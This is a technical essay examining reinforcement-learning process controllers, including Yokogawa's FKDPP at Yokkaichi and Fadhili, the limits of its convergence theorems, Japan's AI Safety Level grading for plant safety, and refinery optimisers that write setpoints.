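The estimate contains little information about states far from the stored samples. At a distance of $3\rho$ the kernel has dropped to about 0.0001, so in a state unlike any in training all the preferences shrink towards zero, and the policy chooses an action based on tiny differences between them. The resulting valve position looks like any other. The test for storing a sample could reveal the problem, because it returns a value near 1 for unfamiliar situations and near 0 for familiar ones. An engineer could use that value to trigger a fallback, although Yokogawa does not mention such a check in its account of the Yokkaichi test.

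### The factorial split: many valves

If a policy controls four valves with five settings each, there are $5^4 = 625$ combinations, and a joint table must hold a preference for each combination in every state. Giving each valve its own list of five preferences reduces this to $4 \times 5 = 20$ entries per state. With ten valves, the joint table would have 9,765,625 entries per state, compared with 50 for separate lists.

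In his thesis, Cui had the same problem with a simulated arm of 20 joints, where five moves per joint give about 95 trillion combinations. He avoided it by letting the arm move only one joint at a time, which left 81 actions. This is often a poor option in a plant, because several valves may have to move together.

However, twenty numbers cannot carry all the information in 625. For example, two feed valves that must stay in balance might earn 1 point when both are open or both are closed, and nothing when only one is open. Adding a separate score for each valve cannot reproduce this, because the two balanced combinations should total 2 and the two unbalanced ones 0, yet both totals contain the same four scores. A factored policy therefore cannot score a combination as such, but it can still coordinate the valves through the state, since both lists can depend on the same sensors. For instance,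 both can favour "open" when a tank is high.

Splitting the table by valve can't have mattered much at Yokkaichi, because two valves with five settings each would need only 25 entries in a joint table, compared with 10 in a factored one.

### The simulated vinyl acetate plant

The conference paper that introduced FKDPP in August 2018 applied it to a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate monomer, a raw material for paints and adhesives. Such plants recycle unreacted material, so a disturbance in one unit can travel through the others and return to it.

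Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, then controlled the whole process in a commercial simulator. They kept the factorial split but replaced the exact kernel with Fast-food, an approximation that takes less computation, so the algorithm in this study is, strictly speaking, FFDPP. It learned a stable policy that increased vinyl acetate output and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. According to Indian Chemical News, Hiroaki Kanokogi, a Yokogawa manager and co-author of the study, said the learning took 30 trials on the plant simulator.

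Matching a good model-based controller is a respectable result for an algorithm that starts without the plant's equations, but it gives little reason to replace APC where APC already works. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a 2024 survey, describes the vinyl acetate work as "model-free", which means only that the algorithm itself doesn't use the equations. The simulator still uses them, so someone had to write them first.

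The 30 trials probably also understate the effort. A follow-up on the same process, *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, says that setting up an RL algorithm takes a great deal of time, much of it spent tuning the algorithm's own parameters. Each attempt with a different $\eta$ or kernel width requires another training run, and the 30 trials cover only the successful one.

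### The three-tank rig

In 2019 Yokogawa tried the method on real equipment, a water rig from its training centre. A pump lifts water to the top of three tanks, and the water runs down through the middle and bottom tanks and back to a reservoir. The task is to hold the bottom tank at 30% full by adjusting the valve that feeds the top tank. This is awkward to do by hand because the bottom level responds only after a delay.

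Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used KDPP without the factorial split, as there was only one valve. Every two seconds the policy changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. Its reward was

$$R = 0.1\,(30 - |h - 30|),$$

where $h$ is the bottom tank's level in per cent, so the most it could earn was 3 points a step. A trial began with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 steps, after which the algorithm updated the policy. Thirty trials made up one training run, which took about four hours, and the team did ten runs for each of two designs. In the first, the policy received one reading per step of the three levels, two flows and the valve position. In the second it received four readings per step, half a second apart.

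| Controller | Time to settle near 30% | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| RL, one reading per step | did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| RL, four readings per step | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The second design learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the level reached 30%. It hardly overshot, while the PID controller overshot and took more than twice as long to settle.

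But the comparison overstates the learned policy's advantage. The PID controller used only the bottom level, while the policy also had the upstream levels, which change earlier. The team tuned the PID controller with the Ziegler-Nichols ultimate-sensitivity method, which dates from 1942 and is well known for producing overshoot. An engineer who cared about overshoot would have adjusted the result. Once settled, the PID controller was also more accurate, averaging 0.04 percentage points from the target against 1.36 for the policy. The published results cover filling an empty tank to a single target, the task the policy had trained on.

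The first design failed even though it had the same algorithm, reward and number of trials as the later design. The two differed only in how often the policy received readings. The first may have failed because a single set of readings doesn't show how fast the levels are moving. On a water rig, such a failure wastes an afternoon. Takami and colleagues listed safety among the matters for future development.

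### What the mathematics proves

For a problem with finitely many states and actions, and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, Azar and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy can fall short after round $k$. Let $\Delta_k$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the best possible expected total reward and the policy's own. With the most favourable $\eta$, which is infinite, their result simplifies to

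$$\Delta_k \le \frac{8\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3\,(k+1)}.$$

A finite $\eta$ loosens the bound, more so when there are many actions. The bound still shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, so the exact algorithm converges on the best policy.

However, the bound is uninformative after 30 rounds. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and the discount factor of 0.95 that Cui used in simulations, the right side is $60{,}800/(k+1)$, or about 1,960 points at $k = 30$. All possible totals lie between −20 and 20, so no policy can fall short by more than 40. The bound falls below 40 only after about 1,520 rounds. The good results from 30 trials are therefore experimental findings that the theorem neither predicts nor supports.

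Practical versions also make errors in every update, from noisy samples and from the kernel fit. For these, Azar and colleagues prove that the shortfall eventually falls to at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the size of the errors after averaging over all rounds. For comparable older algorithms, the bound depends on the worst error in any single round. This is a real advantage, because random errors average out. Systematic ones don't, and at a discount factor of 0.95 the formula multiplies them by 760. Preferences that a factored table cannot represent would be a systematic error of this kind. To use the bound, an engineer would also need $\bar\varepsilon$ for every state, including states that training never reached.

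Azar and colleagues' own experiments used far more data. In one test, a chain of 2,500 states with two actions each, they drew 100,000 samples for each state-action pair, or 500 million in all, and reported that using significantly fewer made the solutions dramatically worse. A training run on the water rig had 6,000 steps. So few samples are enough because the kernel builds in the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. That assumption is usually reasonable in a plant, but the theorem does not establish it.

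Even a tight bound on lost reward would not limit the level in a tank. If the reward subtracts the squared distance from the target and discounting is ignored, a tank that stands 10 centimetres too high for 100 hours loses as much reward as one that stands a metre too high for one hour. In a 3-metre tank with a 2-metre target, the first error is a nuisance and the second fills the tank to the brim, but any bound that allows the first also allows the second.

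Making safety the whole reward would not turn the bound into a useful safety guarantee in practice. The reward could be −1 for every step above the trip level and 0 otherwise. If some policy can avoid the trip level altogether, the theorem then limits the expected discounted number of steps above it. After 30 rounds that limit would again be about 1,960, although the discounted number can't exceed 20, and bringing the limit below 0.01 would take about six million rounds. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion. The policy would also have no reason to save steam or make good product.

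Later work in the same line seeks a different property, monotonic improvement, meaning that each new policy scores at least as well as the last. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) derives it from the same kind of penalty, and the follow-up on vinyl acetate reports it even with badly chosen parameters. Monotonic improvement also concerns expected reward, which can rise even as rare overflows become more likely. None of these results bounds a temperature, a pressure or a level in a real plant. That would require calculating which states the plant can reach under the policy, or using a model-based filter to check each action before it reaches the valve.

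### From simulator to plant

The mathematics also applies only to the system that produced the samples, so if they came from a simulator, even a perfect proof would not extend to the real plant or building.

Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, described FKDPP as having "no overdependency on simulator accuracy" in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). The claim is partly justified, because a policy that reads the level every few seconds or minutes can correct for a steam valve that passes 10% more than the simulator assumed, much as a PID loop would. Errors in timing are more dangerous. The policy on the water rig succeeded by closing the valve before the level reached its target. If it had learned to do this in a simulator whose delay was too short, it would have closed the real valve too late and overshot. The rig experiment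 doesn't show how well FKDPP tolerates such errors, because the policy trained on the same equipment it controlled.

For newer projects, Yokogawa fits the simulator to plant data instead of building it from design equations. In the workflow in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), deep learning produces a simulator from two years of the plant's operating history, RL trains a policy in it, and Yokogawa installs the policy at the site. This removes most of the work of writing equations and captures wear and quirks that design documents miss. But if the level goes outside the range that operators kept to, a fitted simulator may not conserve mass, whereas one built from design equations still does. Outside that range, a fitted simulator has the same weakness as offline RL.

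Bloor and colleagues discuss further training on the real plant, which can adapt a policy to the true dynamics but also brings trial and error back into the plant. Yokogawa avoids that risk by installing a fixed policy, so the checks and the operators must catch any remaining mismatch between the policy and the plant's dynamics.

### Yokogawa's claims of explainability and robustness

Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP but doesn't define it. The algorithm's mathematics makes it explainable in a limited sense. Each preference is a weighted sum over stored samples, so an engineer can look up which samples contributed most to a decision, which is much harder with a deep neural network. This may show that the policy closed a valve because the situation resembled certain moments in training, but it doesn't explain why closing the valve was right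 in terms of heat and liquid. The operators who telephoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the controller evidently didn't find its actions self-explanatory.

The same list includes the claim of "same safety as conventional systems", on the grounds that the AI is "highly robust" and connects directly to existing control systems. According to a footnote, the AI can handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent", but the announcement doesn't quantify that extent. A useful test would vary the simulator's delays, valve capacities and feed composition, and report how far each could drift before the policy failed to keep the level within its band. The year of operation at Yokkaichi is decent evidence of robustness to the weather there, but it can't replace testing the policy to failure.

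Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that the policy learns boundaries it cannot cross, and that the program adds a punishment as the policy moves away from the desired outcome. He is describing a penalty in the reward, which discourages the policy from crossing a boundary but does not prevent it. He expects a typical project to take one to two years. Modelling and engineering can go faster, he said, but the company wants the controller tested and validated before it runs a plant.

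## How Japan's plant-safety guideline grades a learned controller

How much testing a learned controller needs depends on the harm a wrong output could do and on what stands between that output and the plant. Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* give a method for working this out. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, whose members are METI, FDMA and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, published the first edition in November 2020 and the second in March 2021, seven months into the Yokkaichi project.

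In interviews for the guideline, one plant owner said that nobody had assessed AI's reliability well enough, so the company would use it only on non-critical equipment. The owner added that such equipment might not need maintenance anyway. The council wanted to help companies like this one decide where to use AI and explain the decision to managers, neighbours and regulators.

The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) sent the guideline's second edition to Japan's prefectures as advice, not regulation, with a covering notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021). The guideline has more weight for inspections, because under a 2020 notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, companies may use AI in statutory inspections and are to consider safety with the help of such material. A controller that moves a valve is not performing an inspection, so an owner who grades it with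 the guideline appears to do so by choice.

### From a wrong output to a level

The council separates two requirements for a learned component. "Performance" concerns productivity, where single mistakes matter little if the average is good. "Risk avoidance" concerns preventing single mistakes that could injure people or damage the plant. The grade for risk avoidance, called the AI Safety Level (AISL), is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1.

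Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The other three levels subdivide the range below SIL 1, where conventional equipment needs only standard quality control. Machine learning has no established equivalent of standard quality control, so the council adopted a finer scale from AIST, a national research institute with a general guideline on machine-learning quality.

An AISL measures how much the plant requires of the learned component, not how well the component performs. A controller is rated AISL 0 instead of 0.2 because its owner has concluded that less depends on it, not because it is safer.

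To find the level, the owner estimates the worst harm a wrong output could cause and then looks at what people do with the output before it reaches the plant. The table below gives the levels, with the severity criteria shortened.

| Severity of a wrong output | Output goes directly to the plant | A person confirms the component's decision | Output only informs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
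| I: death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | * | * | * |
| II: injury needing medical attention, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | * | * | 0.2 |
| III: scratches, or direct damage below ¥10 million | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| III′: as III, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV: no injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A star means that safety may depend too much on the learned component for a quick look-up to be enough. The owner must either change the design and start again, such as by adding independent protection or a human check, or carry out a full SIL assessment. At severity I, where wrong advice could kill someone, even the advisory column has a star, so an operator's judgement doesn't excuse the owner from the assessment.

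The table treats dangerous errors as frequent regardless of how often they occur, so it is strict on a controller that rarely errs. A full assessment can consider their actual frequency.

The two columns with a human check are hard to tell apart. In the middle column, the component makes a decision and a person always verifies it, while in the right-hand column it makes no decision and only supplies information. A program that proposes opening a valve to 43% could fit either. The council puts such proposals in the right-hand column in its example of a program that optimises plant operation. At severity II, the choice of column determines whether the grade is a level of 0.2 or a star.

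### The full assessment and the ban on SIL 2

In a full assessment, engineers apply the functional-safety standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 to all the safety-related systems together and work out what share of the task the learned component must perform. If that share requires no SIL, the level comes from the table, or is AISL 0.2 where the table has a star. If it requires SIL 1, the level is AISL 1. The council prohibits giving a learned component a safety function of SIL 2 or higher, so an owner who gets that result must redesign the system.

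The council based this ban on international discussions as of March 2021 and said it would follow them in later revisions. The required failure rates make the caution easier to understand. A SIL 1 function that the plant calls on only occasionally may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of those calls, and each higher level is ten times stricter. It takes about 30 tests without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a component fails less than once in 10 calls. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 calls takes about 300 such tests. All of them must be representative of real emergencies, which a plant seldom has on record.

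The council points out that such probabilities are difficult to apply to software, and that IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques for it instead. Meeting the AISL 1 requirements therefore doesn't make a learned component usable as SIL 1 equipment. The developer still has to comply with IEC 61508.

Oddly, at severity III the rules can place the same demands on the model whether or not a person confirms each decision. With confirmation, the level is 0.2. Without it, the cell has a star, but a full assessment that assigns no SIL brings the level back to 0.2. In that case, the human check only spares the owner the assessment.

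### Limits and interlocks count differently

The council calls setpoint limits and similar logic external safety mechanisms. Such a mechanism lowers the AISL by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if it runs constantly and its design is based on a SIL assessment. If it is software, engineers must take special care to keep it independent of the learned component. The reduction doesn't apply in starred cells, so an output limit alone can't make a direct-writing controller acceptable at severity III.

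An interlock or emergency shutdown system is counted earlier in the calculation. It reduces the harm that follows from the controller's output without changing the output itself, so the owner may choose a lower row of the table. The owner needs to justify this choice adequately and confirm the system's reliability by the methods in the functional-safety standards. If no injury or direct damage remains possible, the level is AISL 0.

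An interlock can therefore improve the grade much more than a limit can. This is reasonable because a high-level trip responds to the level in the tank, whatever caused it, while a limit restricts only the values the controller writes.

The council does not count a second learned model as a backup. It considers real redundancy difficult to achieve with several learned components for now, and it grades an ensemble of models as a single component.

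### A worked example

The following example is invented and does not come from the guideline. A learned controller chooses the setpoint for the 3-metre tank described earlier. The liquid is harmless, and the worst result of a bad setpoint is a severity III overflow, which costs ¥3 million to clean up and leaves somebody with a grazed hand.

| Design | AISL |
|---|---|
| The operator decides on every value | 0.1 |
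| The same, with a qualifying external safety mechanism | 0 |
| The controller writes its values directly | * |
| The same, after a full assessment that assigns no SIL | 0.2 |
| The controller writes directly, and an independent trip reliably prevents the overflow | 0 |

When the same policy on the same tank moves from giving advice to direct control, its grade rises from nearly the bottom of the scale to a level that requires a redesign or a full assessment. Adding the trip lowers the grade to zero. However, the owner can justify choosing the lower row only if the trip is actually independent, with its own level sensor.

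The last line of the table also depends on whether the owner chooses to count lost business. Each trip stops the tank's feed and may reduce production. Direct damage covers repair, cleaning, disposal and emergency response, but not lost business. The council requires the owner to count lost business only if the owner is introducing the AI partly to prevent it. An owner who counts it and expects a "minor loss of profit" is back at severity III and the star.

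### What a level requires of the developers

The AISL determines how strictly developers must handle eight aspects of the learned component, which cover its data, model, underlying software and maintenance in service. AISL 0.1 corresponds to requirement level 1, AISL 0.2 to level 2 and AISL 1 to level 3. The performance grade also sets a requirement level, and developers must meet the stricter of the two.

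For the analysis of requirements, developers at level 1 must record the main things that could degrade the component's quality, such as a change of season or product. At level 2, they must also analyse systematically how that loss of quality would affect the whole system. At level 3, they must use an engineering method such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They may also satisfy a requirement by explaining why it doesn't apply.

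No level specifies an accuracy or a failure rate. The plant owner and the vendor agree on those figures between themselves. AISL 0.2 therefore shows that the developers followed a certain process, but an outsider can't infer from it how often the policy makes a dangerous mistake.

Some of the advice is specific to optimising plant operation, the use the council has in mind for RL. The council requires tests before an RL system starts operating in a plant, although developers in other fields may deploy one untested and let it improve in use. It also wants developers to verify the simulator thoroughly and check that the data include disturbances such as weather. It recommends measures such as limiting the output range, because an optimiser that pushes conditions to the limit may make the plant unstable.

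The council also advises updating the model after equipment or operating procedures change. This fits poorly with Yokogawa's later claim that the Yokkaichi model needed no change after the plant was modified.

Under the council's approach, developers don't have to make a learned component's dangerous outputs as rare as possible if the component has no safety function and limits and operators stop those outputs from reaching the plant.

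### JSR and Yokogawa: operators decide on each value

The council published seven worked assessments from real projects with the second edition. Two of them, both in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), concern plant operation.

Yokogawa and JSR described the Yokkaichi project as it stood before the policy took control. The policy was meant to do at least as well as manual operation, and then to save energy by making finer adjustments than operators could. Its output stayed within safe operating specifications, and operators decided on each value. The companies tested it on a year of operating data from the real plant.

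The companies set two requirements for risk avoidance, the limited output range and stable output under various conditions. They translated the second into keeping the "prediction accuracy of operating parameters" above a certain level. This is a strange measure for RL because, as the council notes, the training data contain no correct answers. If the companies measured accuracy against the operators' choices in the test year, a high score would mean that the policy chose much as the operators did, although its purpose was to do better. The summary doesn't explain the measure or give a threshold.

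It doesn't give an AISL either. Because operators decide on every value, the project fits the right-hand column, which gives an AISL of 0.2 at severity II and 0.1 at severity III before any reduction. In the council's generic example of the same arrangement, reliable limits and an emergency shutdown system lead to no SIL and an AISL between 0 and 0.2.

Ten months after the summary appeared, the policy began controlling the two valves directly. This moved the controller to the left-hand column, where severities I to III all have stars, so the published record can't be used to assess the closed-loop controller. In its answers to common questions, the council suggests that owners consider in advance how the level would rise if they later reduced the human checks. JSR and Yokogawa may well have done this, but they do not appear to have published a grade for closed-loop operation.

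It is also unclear from the record whether the output limit would have qualified for the one-step reduction. The companies list the limit as a requirement on the learned component, and the summary does not show whether separate logic enforced it.

### ENEOS and Preferred Networks: the system writes directly

ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks submitted a system that sends its output directly to the plant without an operator's approval. It uses supervised learning, not RL. The model learns from historical process data how plant conditions relate to later product properties and flow rates. The system then calculates the operating parameters that should stabilize the plant and give the best combination of production and energy use. This seems closer to model predictive control with a learned model than to a trained policy.

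Like JSR and Yokogawa, the companies limited the output to a range of allowable safe operation. They also required the system to indicate whether the plant is inside or outside the range of conditions covered by its training, with the message "this is an unknown field" when it is outside. The Yokkaichi record has no such requirement. The companies also wanted to limit how often the system wrongly reports familiar conditions.

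A limit on the output can't detect unfamiliar conditions, because every valve position may be within its permitted range while the feed and temperatures form a combination that isn't in the model's training data. When operators decide on each value, they may recognise an unusual situation themselves, which might explain why JSR and Yokogawa didn't ask for a warning about such conditions in 2021. That explanation no longer held once the policy set the values directly.

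The warning comes from the learned system and can itself be wrong. The summary gives no acceptable error rate and doesn't specify whether the warning returns the plant to conventional control or only informs the operators, who continue to monitor the plant.

The summary gives no AISL for this system either, but according to the guideline, the companies chose the highest performance grade for keeping production and energy efficiency above a set value. That grade alone requires level 2 work from the developers, even if interlocks and safety valves reduce the AISL to 0.

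### Whether approval and limits justify a lighter demand

The council argues that no learned component can be right every time, because data are only samples of reality, so plants should combine it with existing systems and people to stay safe. This is a sound starting point, since engineers know how to test a trip or a range check, and a working trip protects the tank whether the fault is in the policy or a valve. Requiring the policy to be nearly perfect would probably stop most projects without making plants much safer.

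The grading is weaker in how it credits human approval. It gives the same credit whether the operator has half an hour and a clear display or is tired and accepts every suggestion. The council leaves operators' procedures and manuals outside the guideline's scope, so an owner can lower the AISL because of a human check without using the guideline to examine how well the check works.

The credit for limits has a similar gap. A SIL assessment can show that a limit will work reliably, but the reduction is one step whether the limit is tight or loose. Equipment specifications rule out settings that the equipment can't withstand, but they still permit a setpoint that becomes dangerous when a surge arrives, such as 2.3 metres in the tank. The definition of an external safety mechanism also allows logic that stops an output when it conflicts with another system's judgement. An owner could use this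 to check each setpoint against the current inflow, but would get no extra credit for it.

The guideline also covers only wrong outputs from the learned component. It excludes hardware failures and cyberattacks, so a frozen computer at Yokkaichi would not count. The council warns that following the guideline alone cannot make a whole plant safe.

Finally, owners and vendors grade their own projects. The council suggests that the staff who check quality may need some independence from the developers, but it doesn't require an outside assessor. It does insist that the owner take part, because a vendor can't easily judge what a wrong output would do to a particular plant.

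### Later editions and present use

The plant guideline's second edition mainly added explanations, answers to common questions and the seven examples, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. No third edition appears to have followed, so the plant guideline still builds on the first edition of AIST's general guideline, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン*, although the general guideline had reached its third edition by August 2022.

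The ban on SIL 2 likewise dates from before the Yokkaichi policy controlled a valve. In slides introducing the guideline, METI and its partner bodies expected AI mainly to support people's judgements and responses for the time being. This may be why the council's generic example of an optimiser only advises, and why the guideline gives little guidance on handing control back when a system that controls the plant directly fails.

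FDMA reported growing adoption in 2021 but gave no figures. The clearest signs of later use come from outside process control. In March 2022, the secretariat of an industrial-safety committee at Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) proposed using the guideline's record form to evaluate AI technologies that had no field data yet. Applicants would check themselves against the form, and the results would serve as evidence of reliability. For technologies already tried in the field, the secretariat preferred to start from measured error rates and make the guideline optional.

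Kawai, Onodera and colleagues describe a draft guideline for nuclear power plants in *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*. They say in their Japanese abstract that they based the draft on the plant-safety guideline and reworked its simplified grading of risk avoidance for nuclear use. Several of them work at Mitsubishi Research Institute, which also prepared material for the original guideline, so the draft shows that the guideline's method has spread but is not an independent endorsement of the grading.

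## The Fadhili gas plant and refinery optimisers

The Yokkaichi policy controls two valves on one column. In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several policies trained with the same algorithm, FKDPP, were together controlling a gas-treatment unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant handles a far more dangerous material than butadiene. Oil refineries have bought a different kind of learned controller, which chooses targets for the existing control system, and that system still operates the valves.

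### Washing gas with amine

Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, called acid gases because they form weak acids in water. Hydrogen sulphide at about 0.1% in air can kill within minutes, and gas buyers often accept only a few parts per million. Digital Refining's *Contracts signed to build Fadhili gas plant* gives the planned daily output as 1.5 billion standard cubic feet of sales gas and 4,000 tonnes of sulphur, which corresponds to roughly 4,250 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide.

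The usual way to remove it is to wash the gas with a solution of an amine, a weak base related to ammonia. The gas rises through a pressurised column, the absorber, while the solution runs down. The reaction is reversible:

$$\text{R}_3\text{N} + \text{H}_2\text{S} \rightleftharpoons \text{R}_3\text{NH}^+ + \text{HS}^-.$$

The solution absorbs acid gas when it is cool and under pressure, and releases it when it is hot and at low pressure. The loaded, or "rich", solution therefore goes to a second column, the regenerator, where steam heat drives the acid gas out. The "lean" solution is then cooled and pumped back to the absorber.

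If $n$ is the acid gas to be removed and $L$ the flow of amine, both in kilomoles per hour, then

$$n = L\,(\alpha_{rich} - \alpha_{lean}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of acid gas that each mole of amine carries. Suppose a unit has to remove 1,000 kilomoles an hour, with $\alpha_{lean}$ at 0.05 and $\alpha_{rich}$ at 0.45. It needs 2,500 kilomoles of amine an hour, or about 570 cubic metres of a typical solution. At 120 kilograms of steam per cubic metre, regeneration takes about 68 tonnes of steam an hour. Cutting the circulation to 2,200 kilomoles saves about 8 tonnes of steam, but each mole of amine then has to carry more, and $\alpha_{rich}$ rises to about 0.50. Fuller solution absorbs less readily and corrodes steel faster.

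The other way to save is to use less steam per cubic metre, which affects purity more directly. The lean solution is the last liquid the gas contacts before leaving the absorber, so it limits how clean the gas can get. Operators usually run extra circulation and steam to allow for changes in the feed and for hot days, when the coolers return warmer solution that absorbs less. A controller that adjusts both flows to the conditions can run with less of that margin.

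Chai (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa conference presentation, recommends FKDPP for trade-offs of this kind between energy, quality and yield.

### Several agents at Fadhili

Yokogawa (2025) says that "multiple, coordinated AI agents" directly control the acid gas removal unit. Each agent is a trained policy that handles its own part of the job. Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control* adds that the agents took over areas that had been hard to automate and that people had run by hand.

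Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to the plant's control system, CENTUM VP, to use the existing safety functions. The rollout had three phases, each covering more sections of the unit, until the agents controlled the core process. Yokogawa has not said which sections came first, how many agents there are, or which valves or setpoints they adjust.

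It also hasn't described an advisory stage like the six months at Yokkaichi, the limits on the agents' outputs, or how an operator stops them. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that engineers tested the agents against a wide range of simulated disturbances and left the plant's interlocks intact, but gives no source for either statement. A plant with this much hydrogen sulphide would normally also have an SIS, separate from CENTUM VP, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

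The Japanese guideline would call for a full SIL assessment or a redesign unless independent protection removed the danger, but it doesn't bind a Saudi plant. Neither company has said what assessment it carried out instead.

It is harder to judge what happens after a stop at Fadhili than at Yokkaichi, because nobody has published even the limited detail available for the Yokkaichi column. Chai shows a PID loop holding that column's liquid level while operators set two waste-heat valves by hand, so more automatic control may have remained there after a stop than Yokogawa's earlier accounts suggest.

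### The reported savings

The initial results were 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, steadier operation and far less manual intervention. Yokogawa released these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not give a baseline, the length of the trial or tonnages.

"Amine usage" could mean two things, because the plant recirculates its amine rather than using it up. If Yokogawa means the circulation rate, the steam saving follows largely from the amine saving, since less solution needs less heat. If it means the fresh amine bought to replace losses, the two savings are more independent. The circulation reading also fits the power figure. If the circulation pumps drew a hypothetical 40% of the unit's electricity, 12.5% less circulation would save about 5% of the total.

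The value of the saved steam depends on its source. Digital Refining describes a neighbouring cogeneration plant designed to supply Fadhili's steam and power from about 470 million standard cubic feet of gas a day. Because the plant makes steam and electricity together, using less steam saves fuel only if the plant can burn less gas or turn the spare heat into electricity.

Neither company appears to have published the finished evaluation by early December 2026. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeats the October figures and still describes the evaluation as in progress. Chai presented Yokogawa's AI control work in July 2026 with Yokkaichi as the worked case and gave no results from Fadhili. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (30 November 2026) describes Aramco's general approach as letting agents act autonomously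 within guardrails that include a human in the loop, but its example is a different application, which adjusts chemical dosing of crude oil.

Savings of this kind are plausible because amine units commonly run with spare circulation. But the only evidence for the reported savings is one announcement by the vendor and its customer, which the trade press has repeated. The announcement gives less detail than the companies gave for Yokkaichi.

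### When several agents share a unit

Suppose one agent sets the amine circulation rate and another sets the steam to the regenerator. An engineer chooses the minimum for each setting by assuming the other is at its normal value. If both agents choose their minimums at the same time, less amine solution reaches the absorber, and it is less clean. The gas can miss its specification even though neither agent has broken a limit.

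Separate limits on steam and circulation permit every combination of values within them, which forms a rectangle on a graph. The gas stays clean everywhere in that rectangle except one corner. Engineers can shrink the rectangle to exclude that corner, which gives up some of the savings, or make the minimum for steam depend on the current circulation. The second option needs a model of the unit and logic that receives both agents' outputs.

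A trip on high hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas would respond to the joint effect, but it would also shut off the gas supply, so a plant can't use it for routine coordination.

Each agent's behaviour also changes how the plant responds to the others. Suppose the first agent controls circulation and the second controls steam. Raising circulation by 1% improves purity by 1 unit and cools the regenerator by 0.5 degrees, while raising steam by 1% improves purity by 0.5 units and warms the regenerator by 1 degree. If the first agent raises circulation by 1% and the second adds 0.5% more steam to hold the regenerator's temperature, purity improves by 1.25 units, 25% more than if steam were fixed.

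Control engineers call the ratio of the two effects, here 1/1.25 or 0.8, the relative gain, and have long used it to decide which PID loop should move which valve. An increase of 25% is usually harmless, but when the interaction is much stronger, a controller that worked well alone can over-correct, disturb the other and start an oscillation. Limits on the size of each output don't prevent this, because the outputs can oscillate well within them. A learned policy has no single fixed gain to put into the formula, so the practical test is to run the agents together in the simulator.

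This matters when agents are introduced in phases, because an agent trained or tested in the first phase, while people still run the other sections, will be working alongside other agents by the third. Training all the agents together would solve much of the problem, but if an operator then switched off the steam agent, the circulation agent would be running in conditions that its training may not have covered. Engineers could test all 16 on/off combinations of the four agents, or they could make stopping one agent stop the rest, which is simpler but requires operators to take over all four jobs at once.

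Yokogawa hasn't explained what "coordinated" means, which is probably the most important missing technical detail for a unit like Fadhili's. The company might have trained the agents together on a shared reward, the agents might exchange information, or some higher-level logic might settle conflicts between them.

### Refinery optimisers that write targets

Imubit, an American software company, sells refineries what it calls closed-loop AI optimisation. The best account is a 2025 article in the refining journal PTQ by Travis Legrande of Big West Oil, an Imubit customer, and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit. It covers Big West's refinery in North Salt Lake City, Utah, which processes about 36,000 barrels a day.

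They confirm that the controller uses RL. Engineers first build "inferentials", which use continuous measurements to estimate product properties that a laboratory tests only a few times a day. They then train a neural network on years of operating records until it can simulate the unit. The controller learns by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of runs in that simulator. A copy of the controller at the refinery connects to the APC layer or the DCS. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026), an article by an Imubit consultant, describes the same sequence.

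Imubit calls this "offline reinforcement learning". Legrande and McCloud warn that the model won't learn how the process responds to setpoints that have hardly moved over a unit's recorded history, a common weakness of learning from records. Big West's data system had also been compressing its records in a way that hid such responses, and the refinery had to change how it stored data before the project could go ahead.

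Its first controller ran a debutaniser, a column that separates light hydrocarbons from gasoline. The column was too small and often flooded, which happens when vapour rises so fast that liquid can't drain down through the trays. Operators avoided flooding by accepting lower output, and when the column was the bottleneck, the refinery had to limit its catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products. The controller adjusts the heat at the bottom of the column and a temperature at the top together. According to PTQ, throughput rose by 2%.

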